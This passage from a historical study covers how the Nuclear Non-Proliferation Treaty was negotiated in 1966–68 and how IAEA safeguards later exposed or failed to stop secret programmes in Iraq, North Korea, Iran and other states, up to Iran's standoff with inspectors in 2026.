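| Joint, December 1966 | Banned | Allowed in peacetime |

Alberque dates the agreement to one week in September 1966. Timerbaev describes more than two further months of bargaining and says Moscow accepted the American approach only on 10 November. His account is more convincing because he was there. The negotiators had agreed on both articles by early December and never changed them.

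The result was close to what Khrushchev and Gromyko had offered in the autumn of 1963. The United States gave up a fleet it had almost abandoned, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to an arrangement it had been ready to tolerate. The delay came partly from allies on both sides and partly from mistrust. American officials could not tell whether Moscow wanted to stop proliferation or break up NATO, and Soviet officials suspected that any NATO committee might be the MLF under another name.

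### What the silence permitted

The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control", and it does not mention nuclear sharing. American negotiators told the Soviets that control meant being able to fire a weapon without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. The Soviets did not dispute this but said that control also covered possession and custody.

The West Germans wanted something firmer. In January 1967 Foster assured their ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, he also wanted to avoid antagonising the Soviets by emphasising weapons aimed at their bloc. The United States gave its allies a list of interpretations and, on 28 April 1967, gave the same list to the Soviet delegation. Under these interpretations, American warheads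 could stay on allied territory under American control. The allies could own the aircraft and missiles that would carry them and could take part in nuclear planning. A future European federation could inherit British or French weapons if it was a real state with its own foreign and defence policy.

Nuclear sharing was meant to let allied forces use the weapons in a war, but that would look very much like the kind of transfer the treaty bans. Rusk answered this problem in July 1968 by telling senators that the treaty would no longer apply if war broke out, although its text contains no such exception.

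Roshchin replied to the list on 27 May 1967 that the Soviet Union would not be bound by one side's interpretation, and he objected specifically to the European federation. He did not challenge the weapons in Europe or the planning committee. His silence on these was stronger evidence of consent than silence usually is, because the Americans had warned that they could not ratify the treaty if Moscow objected. The Soviet Union also had an interest in the same freedom, because it kept or might want to keep its own weapons in Eastern Europe.

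Timerbaev disliked nuclear sharing and called it a relic of the Cold War, but he considered it legal. His opinion deserves particular weight because he had negotiated for the Soviet Union. Alberque, by contrast, was a NATO official answering Russian accusations, first made in 2014, that sharing violates the treaty.

### Safeguards and Euratom

Articles I and II took a few months to negotiate, but Article III took more than a year. It deals with safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Under the first American draft, states would have agreed only to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards. "Equivalent" safeguards meant those of Euratom, the nuclear organisation of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had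 its own inspectors.

The Soviet Union argued that Euratom amounted to allies inspecting allies. Keeny agreed that it was "clearly self-monitoring" and feared that other regions would copy it with a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". The Euratom governments replied that their system worked and that outside inspectors might steal industrial secrets. In March 1967 Foster proposed a transition of up to three years, after which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if Euratom and the IAEA had not reached agreement. The West German government rejected this.

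Two American and two Soviet diplomats found a solution that spring while riding a mountain railway above Lake Geneva. Timerbaev suggested that each country could negotiate its safeguards agreement with the IAEA alone or together with other states. Euratom could then negotiate as a group, but the IAEA would still have to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. A colleague of Timerbaev's had noticed a similar provision in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which had the advantage of coming from neither superpower.

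The negotiators took months to persuade their own governments to accept the idea. On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen presented identical drafts of the treaty with Article III left blank. In September their delegations agreed on a text for the article and sent it to their capitals for approval. The Americans told Washington that it was Roshchin's plan, and the Soviets told Moscow that it was Foster's. This nearly went wrong when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the "Roshchin plan" with Gromyko, who had been calling it the "Foster plan".

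On 2 November the United States offered a revised version that its allies could accept more easily. In December Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, said that leaders in Moscow regarded it as an ultimatum, but they accepted it in January 1968. Timerbaev presents the result as a Soviet success, while an American official told the West Germans that Washington had refused to go any further and Moscow had given way. Both accounts are partly right, since Moscow got the IAEA as the only body responsible for verifying the treaty and Euratom kept its inspectors.

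Article III requires every non-nuclear party to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but requires no inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. To answer complaints about commercial disadvantage, Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, except those connected with national security. Britain made a similar offer three days later, but the Soviet Union did not accept any safeguards at home until 1985.

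The article also has a gap on exports. A party may sell nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear state only if the material involved is under safeguards. The seller does not have to insist on safeguards at the buyer's other plants, so a country outside the treaty could run both an inspected reactor and an uninspected one. India, Pakistan and Israel benefited from this.

### Peaceful energy and peaceful explosions

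The non-nuclear states wanted something in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. The August 1967 draft recognised their right to develop nuclear energy, but Mexico's representative, Jorge Castañeda, argued that rich countries should also have a legal duty to help poor ones. The final Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable", provided it is exercised in line with Articles I and II. Its second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission compared such duties to a ransom that was getting out of hand.

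The second paragraph of Article IV does not mention Articles I and II. Some developing countries later argued that suppliers therefore could not use fears about proliferation to limit the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. The suppliers thought this contradicted the purpose of the treaty. Their reading seems better, but more careful drafting would have avoided the argument.

Peaceful nuclear explosions caused a sharper dispute. India and Brazil wanted the right to make the devices themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promoted nuclear explosives for digging canals and reservoirs, so they could not easily dismiss the idea. But nobody in Geneva could show how a device for digging a harbour would differ from a bomb, and the superpowers would not allow an exception.

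Article V instead provided for nuclear-weapon states to offer peaceful nuclear explosions as a service for other countries. The nuclear-weapon state would supply and control the device, under international observation, and charge as little as possible, with nothing for research and development. The drafters expected a special international body to manage requests. No government officially asked for an explosion, partly because of the radioactivity and partly because nobody found a convincing economic use.

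### The Mexican amendments and the duty to disarm

Neither superpower's first draft contained an obligation to disarm. Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) proposed one in March 1966, and the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva conference supported the idea in August. The superpowers' joint draft of 1967 still mentioned disarmament only in its preamble.

On 19 September 1967, Mexico proposed an article under which the nuclear powers would negotiate, "with all speed", agreements to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, among other measures. The superpowers kept the duty to negotiate but removed the list of measures. They argued that bargaining over specific measures would delay the treaty, and that stopping the spread of weapons would make later reductions easier. Sweden persuaded them to add that the talks should concern *nuclear* disarmament and an end to the arms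 race "at an early date". Romania wanted concrete steps within five years, but the Soviet Union refused.

Mexico tried again when the General Assembly debated the treaty in May 1968. It wanted Article VI to require negotiations on ending the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. The State Department objected that checking this would mean "standing guard over every weapon". Mexico won changes to Articles IV and V but not the one it sought to Article VI. On 31 May Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, quietly asked the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, whether the United States would accept wording about limiting nuclear weapons and eliminating stocks. Goldberg refused and Kuznetsov dropped the idea. Moscow could therefore claim to have favoured a stronger article, although it had helped to defeat stronger versions that others proposed.

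The final text of Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and names no specific weapons, so a government could negotiate in good faith for years, keep its whole arsenal and argue that it had complied.

### Who counted as a nuclear power, and for how long

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The superpowers chose the date in their August 1967 draft to stop a country from testing a bomb and then claiming the privileges of a nuclear power. France and China qualified even though they had not signed the treaty. A country that had built a bomb but not exploded one by then would count as non-nuclear. The article also brought the treaty into force once the Soviet Union, the United States,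 Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, though Mexico had wanted 60.

The superpowers wanted the treaty to last forever. Italy proposed in October 1967 that it should run for a fixed number of years and then renew itself only for states that had not given notice to leave. Switzerland also wanted a limited term, because nobody could predict how nuclear technology or the military balance would develop. The compromise in Article X set a term of 25 years, followed by a conference that would extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority vote would bind every party, and the conference could not let the treaty end.

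Article X also contains a withdrawal clause based on the one in the PTBT, with the same three months' notice. The NPT adds that a departing party must explain its reasons to the Security Council as well as to the other parties. Brazil and Romania opposed this requirement, which gives the Council time to respond but not the power to refuse permission.

The other articles caused less trouble. Article VII, which Mexico suggested, preserves the right to create regional nuclear-free zones. Article VIII provides for a review conference after five years and allows more at five-year intervals, which gave non-nuclear states a regular occasion to complain about Article VI. It also makes the treaty very hard to amend. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. As Romania proposed, it binds only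 the states that ratify it. Article XI makes the English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts equally authentic.

### Security assurances

A state that gave up nuclear weapons might reasonably ask the nuclear powers not to use them against it. Foster offered a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties unless they took part in an attack supported by a nuclear-armed state. Vorontsov called this unacceptable in February 1968 because it would protect West Germany even though American nuclear weapons were there. He wanted to exclude countries that hosted foreign nuclear weapons, but the United States would not treat its allies differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also feared that any such promise would lead to further restrictions on American weapons.

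The superpowers could agree only to promise help after an attack. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require immediate action by the Council, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. It also welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would help a victim that had joined the NPT.

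The assurance was weak, so India's abstention is easy to understand. The UN Charter already gave the Council responsibility for responding to aggression, and each of the three sponsors could veto action against itself. The government in Beijing gained China's seat, and with it a veto, in 1971.

### The case against the treaty

India had fought China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India might lose Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign the treaty. She answered that with China behind her and Pakistan nearby, she had to keep the option of making nuclear weapons. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, opposed an Indian nuclear explosive programme but also objected to the treaty. He wanted the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and offer stronger guarantees, and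 thought that either every country or none should be free to build peaceful nuclear explosives.

Brazil faced no comparable threat. Its diplomats complained that the treaty would put their country under a "technological freeze for 25 years", and American analysts reported that many Brazilians saw it as an insult to their sovereignty. The foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, told Rusk that Brazil would neither sign the treaty nor campaign against it. Foster's reply to the Brazilians, that the United States did not enjoy having nuclear weapons but was "saddled with" them, was probably not very persuasive.

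Some Italian officials thought that permanently giving up nuclear weapons would make Italy a second-class country. In 1965 their foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed a temporary renunciation that non-nuclear states could end if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. The proposal would have given non-nuclear states some bargaining power, but the non-aligned states in Geneva disliked it because it placed no direct duty on the nuclear powers.

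West German leaders feared that the NPT might outlast NATO and leave their country without an American guarantee or a bomb of its own. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, told Rusk that he did not want German nuclear weapons but thought the treaty would give Moscow an excuse to keep interfering in Germany. The treaty could also have brought down the governing coalition, because Strauss's party opposed it and Willy Brandt's Social Democrats supported it. Johnson, apparently tired of making concessions, joked to a German minister that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty".

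In April 1968 John Gorton, the Australian Prime Minister, told Rusk that he could not give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing how the region would develop. Gorton doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Australia. American experts who visited soon afterwards found that staff at the Australian atomic energy commission were confident that they could make a bomb at very short notice and wanted to have that ability.

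Seaborg, whom Timerbaev quotes, thought that governments complained about industrial disadvantage mostly to hide how hard they found it to renounce the bomb. The records from Canberra and New Delhi partly support him, since security came up quickly in private. But the treaty did impose unequal duties, and India's security problem was real. Australia, Italy and West Germany at least had American protection, however much they doubted it. The main answer to all four countries was that their own restraint would help to restrain their neighbours, but this was little use to India, because China already had the bomb.

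### Warnings about "nuclear pregnancy"

The treaty bans the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons without saying when manufacture begins. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish representative, raised the problem in Geneva. A bomb programme runs from research and planning through the production of material to final assembly. A ban on final assembly alone would apply too late, but a ban that covered scientists' calculations would be hard to police. Myrdal asked for a rule that drew the line between these two stages, but the superpowers decided not to include one.

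On 28 May 1968 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance finished a study for the State Department on what might happen next. He argued that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", the point at which they could assemble and explode a bomb soon after deciding to. A party to the treaty could stockpile fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb's core), experiment with fast reactors, and use ordinary explosives to practise implosion, the method of squeezing the core. It could also develop warship reactors, whose fuel is exempt from IAEA safeguards. It could then withdraw on three months' notice.

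Foster gave senators a stricter interpretation that July. He said an activity's purpose mattered, so building a prototype, or parts useful only in a nuclear explosive, would break the treaty. This would rule out some of the implosion work on Rosecrance's list, if anyone could prove its purpose. But Foster agreed that enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme was legal under safeguards. An inspector could count the material without knowing what the government intended to do with it later.

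Rosecrance did not think Washington could do much to stop such preparations. He recommended keeping American forces and influence abroad so that vulnerable countries would feel less need for a bomb. He named Japan and Australia among those that might build one if the United States withdrew. Rusk received the study on 10 June, two days before the General Assembly voted on the treaty.

### The superpowers' common front

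By then the American and Soviet governments had worked together on the treaty for nearly two years, while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. Their diplomats negotiated almost entirely in English to save time. Each side knew about the other's difficulties with its allies and sometimes helped manage them. In December 1967 Vorontsov warned that they had only a month or two left before the non-nuclear states "ganged up" on them.

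American officials thought that Moscow had first wanted the treaty mainly to restrain West Germany and had later come to fear proliferation more widely, probably because of the Chinese tests and the Six-Day War. Timerbaev agrees that Soviet interest was broader, but the internal Soviet documents he cites show that West Germany was still the main concern in January 1967. Gromyko later told the Soviet leadership that the treaty would make sense only if West Germany joined.

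In the General Assembly, the State Department planned to isolate the few countries close to a bomb from the "overwhelming majority" that had no prospect of making one. This was a good tactic. Such an unequal treaty could win so many votes because most governments were giving up a weapon they could not have built anyway, in return for a promise from neighbours that might have built one.

On 12 June 1968 the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained. France said it would not sign but would behave as if it had. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other states signed on 1 July in Washington, Moscow and London. West Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Pakistan and Brazil did not sign that day.

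## How non-nuclear states kept or broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT came into force on 5 March 1970. Australia, West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified it by mid-1976, and Brazil followed in 1998. The treaty now has 191 parties if one counts North Korea. Most of the non-nuclear parties seem to have kept their promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. But at least five ran secret programmes that seemed aimed at building a bomb, and IAEA inspectors uncovered only one of these mainly through their own work.

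### How safeguards work

Every non-nuclear party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, quotes the official aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses. The state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that contain it. Inspectors check the declaration, and each plant then keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters and leaves.

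A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Some critics think 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

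The IAEA defines timely detection by how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It tries to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel, which is dangerously radioactive and needs chemical processing first, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships out 980. It should have 520 left. If the operators find only 512, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity. But nobody can measure plutonium in liquids, powders and scrap perfectly. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, a gap of 8 is quite likely to be measurement error. Setting the alarm at 16.5 kilograms would keep false alarms to about 5 per cent, but a real diversion of 8 kilograms would set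 it off only about one time in five. The plant would have to lose about 33 kilograms, enough for four bombs, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 per cent.

Inspectors therefore don't rely on the accounts alone. They put seals on containers, leave cameras running in storage areas and take their own samples. An ordinary reactor is easier to check than a plant that processes plutonium, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections in the year to June 2022.

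### When the Board finds non-compliance

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. If the Board agrees that the state has not complied, it tells the state to comply and reports the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council can then impose sanctions, authorise force or take no action.

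Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, considers this picture naive. In practice, inspectors first raise a discrepancy with the plant's operator or the government, and many are resolved at that stage. If a discrepancy remains, analysts compare it with satellite photographs and other information, and the head of the safeguards department decides whether to take it to the Director General. The safeguards agreements also give the Board more freedom than the Statute does, because they allow it to report a state merely because the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

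"Non-compliance" has no agreed definition. Findlay thinks it is better not to have one, because any definition would fail in ambiguous cases. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* that Iran had exploited the resulting inconsistencies. Both have a point, but Alvira points out that the vagueness also leads people to take a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme, when it means only that the state has broken its safeguards agreement.

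According to Findlay, the IAEA's staff had reported eight states to the Board by 2015. The Board found six of them non-compliant, and the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) lists the same six. The durations in the table are approximate.

| State and year of finding | What it hid | How it came to light | How long it had lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Inspections after the Gulf War | 10 years | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
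| Romania, 1992 | A laboratory experiment that separated plutonium | A new government reported it | 6 years | The Board accepted the correction |
| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium separation | Inspectors' samples | 3 years | Withdrawal and six nuclear tests |
| Libya, 2004 | Centrifuges and a bomb design bought abroad | Libya admitted it after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Over 20 years | Libya gave up the equipment |
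| Iran, 2005 and 2025 | Enrichment and plutonium experiments; later, the origin of uranium traces | An exile group exposed a plant; inspectors found the traces | 18 years by 2003 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, air strikes |
| Syria, 2011 | A nearly finished reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 | 6 years | The Security Council took no action |

A finding of non-compliance can involve very little plutonium, as it did in Romania. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, explained in the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1992) that scientists under the former communist regime had separated about 100 milligrams in December 1985, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The new government asked for a special inspection, and the IAEA's Board thanked it and reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes".

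The other five cases were much more serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) treats obstruction of inspectors as by far the most important sign that a state may be hiding something, and finds it in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. Iraq is not on that list because its officials had little need to obstruct inspectors before the war.

### Iraq and the undeclared buildings

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and always found the declared fuel in place. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site, to which the inspectors had no routine access. The IAEA had the right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never used this right to look for a hidden plant.

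National intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash effort to build a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that inspectors knew about. The inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel, but they visited only every six months and might have noticed too late. The war stopped the work before Iraq had a weapon.

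In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. In July the IAEA's Board made its first finding of non-compliance by 31 votes to 1, with Iraq, then a member of the Board, voting against.

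In August, inspectors learned that Iraq had also separated plutonium. Robert Gallucci, deputy head of the UN commission working alongside them, then told the Security Council directly. Findlay reports that Gallucci apparently feared Blix would hesitate to do so, which Blix denied.

By 1998 the inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The American government justified its 2003 invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had revived the programme. The IAEA had found no evidence of this before the invasion, and American search teams found none afterwards. Inspectors therefore understood Iraq much better with broad powers in 2003 than they had with narrow powers in 1990.

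### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA learned that even correct accounts do not show whether a state has material it never declared. In 1992 its Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections and asked governments to report a new plant when they decided to build it. Previously, they had to report it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which each state concludes separately.

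A state with a protocol also has to declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that this lets the IAEA draw a "broader conclusion" about the peaceful use of all the nuclear material in a country. The protocol makes a hidden programme harder to run because the government has to keep many more statements consistent, though inspectors still can't search wherever they like.

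More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. But it is voluntary, and the states that cause most concern may be the least likely to accept it. Egypt has not signed one. Iran signed one but never ratified it, and applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

The IAEA now also uses commercial satellite images and intelligence from member governments. These help it find undeclared sites, but it has to judge whether the intelligence is genuine. In March 2003 it showed that documents supplied by the United States about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

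### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, almost five years late. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990.

Inspectors disproved this within months, using swabs from the plant at Yongbyon. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows when somebody last separated the plutonium. The samples gave several dates, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain hidden waste.

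In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of those sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board found it non-compliant on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice ran out.

In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. President Clinton's government considered bombing Yongbyon, but a war could have destroyed much of Seoul. Former President Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for heavy fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and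 IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The United States and its partners then stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

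This legal argument was weak, because a government that suspends its notice and then invokes new events would reasonably have to restart the three-month notice period. But the other parties have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a member. Even a valid withdrawal would not erase the earlier violations. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017, and according to Hiroshima for Peace, it has refused IAEA monitoring since 2002. No other party has announced its withdrawal.

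The treaty failed in North Korea even though the inspectors did their job. The Agreed Framework stopped the country's reactor from producing plutonium for most of a decade, though critics called it a reward for cheating.

### Iran to 2025

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still following the old 180-day rule on new plants, so it may not have broken its agreement by building in secret. But inspectors then found that it had failed for 18 years to report uranium imports, enrichment tests and plutonium experiments.

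The Board took more than two years to call this non-compliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) contrasts the delay with the routine reporting of Iraq, Romania and North Korea. The Board preferred to act by consensus, and Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour.

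The UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed or extended sanctions. In July 2015 it endorsed a deal under which Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions (resolution reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) called the deal the IAEA's greatest reporting challenge so far. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003.

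Iran was still keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal when President Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. Inspectors also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not give a credible explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that these failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement.

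Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Alvira stresses that the Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb and mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution.

### Iran after the strikes

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it had reached that level, it would have contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check whether that material is still there.

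Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Two months later, the two agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board passed another resolution criticising Iran. Inspectors had by then returned only to undamaged facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

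In its resolution of 10 June 2026, printed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board told Iran to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors, and stressed that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because either country can veto it. The earlier sanctions had already come back into force in 2025.

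In November the IAEA said it could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites. Iran has called safe access "materially impossible", though its president has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

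Iran's complaint has some merit, because Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants even though it had admitted inspectors to them. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it. But Iran could report what has happened to its uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building, and it has not done so. The attacks wrecked the plants and left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent make one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, so even a tenth of the stock Iran held before the attacks would matter.

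Iran has not left the treaty. On 12 November its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. In Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a foreign ministry spokesman says the ministry has received no decision to withdraw and that Iran still considers itself bound.

### South Korea, Egypt and Taiwan

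In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea disclosed this a few months after its Additional Protocol took effect, which suggests that the new declarations made past undeclared work harder to hide. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

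*The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), a critical commentary from Global Issues, argues that South Korea's conduct resembled Iran's up to 2004 and that South Korea had also lied to inspectors. The comparison leaves out the scale of Iran's plants, and South Korea did cooperate once it had confessed. But it is hard to explain why Romania's self-reported experiment counted as non-compliance and South Korea's did not, except that South Korea had allies on the Board and Romania's new leaders were happy to blame their predecessors.

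Egypt's case was similar but milder. In 2004 and 2005 inspectors established that it had failed to report experiments with uranium and thorium, many of them decades old. The Board again made no finding of non-compliance.

Taiwan had a weapons programme, and the United States dealt with it privately. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and lost its seat at the IAEA soon afterwards, when Beijing took over China's representation, but inspections continued. American officials forced Taiwan to stop research on plutonium separation in 1977. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon.

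South Korea's military government had also sought a bomb in the early 1970s. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. In both cases the prospect of losing American protection was more persuasive than inspections. The United States could invoke the NPT as a standard, but it also had strong reasons of its own to stop both programmes.

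### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs during the 1980s, while it was outside the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered their destruction. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the white government was preparing to share power. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 but did not reveal the bombs until March 1993.

South Africa's first declaration covered the uranium but did not mention that it came from weapons. Inspectors had to use years of operating records to work out how much the enrichment plant could have produced, then compare that with what was left. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any back. The government helped them far more than the treaty required, which probably mattered as much as the accounting. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan later joined the treaty as non-nuclear states too,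 and by the end of 1996 they had sent the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia.

### The states that stayed outside

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, so their arsenals do not violate it. Independent estimates in 2025 gave India about 180 warheads, Pakistan about 170 and Israel, which does not acknowledge having any, about 90. South Sudan has not joined either, but it has no nuclear programme.

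India arguably broke a different promise in May 1974, when its first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test peaceful, but Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their rules. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998.

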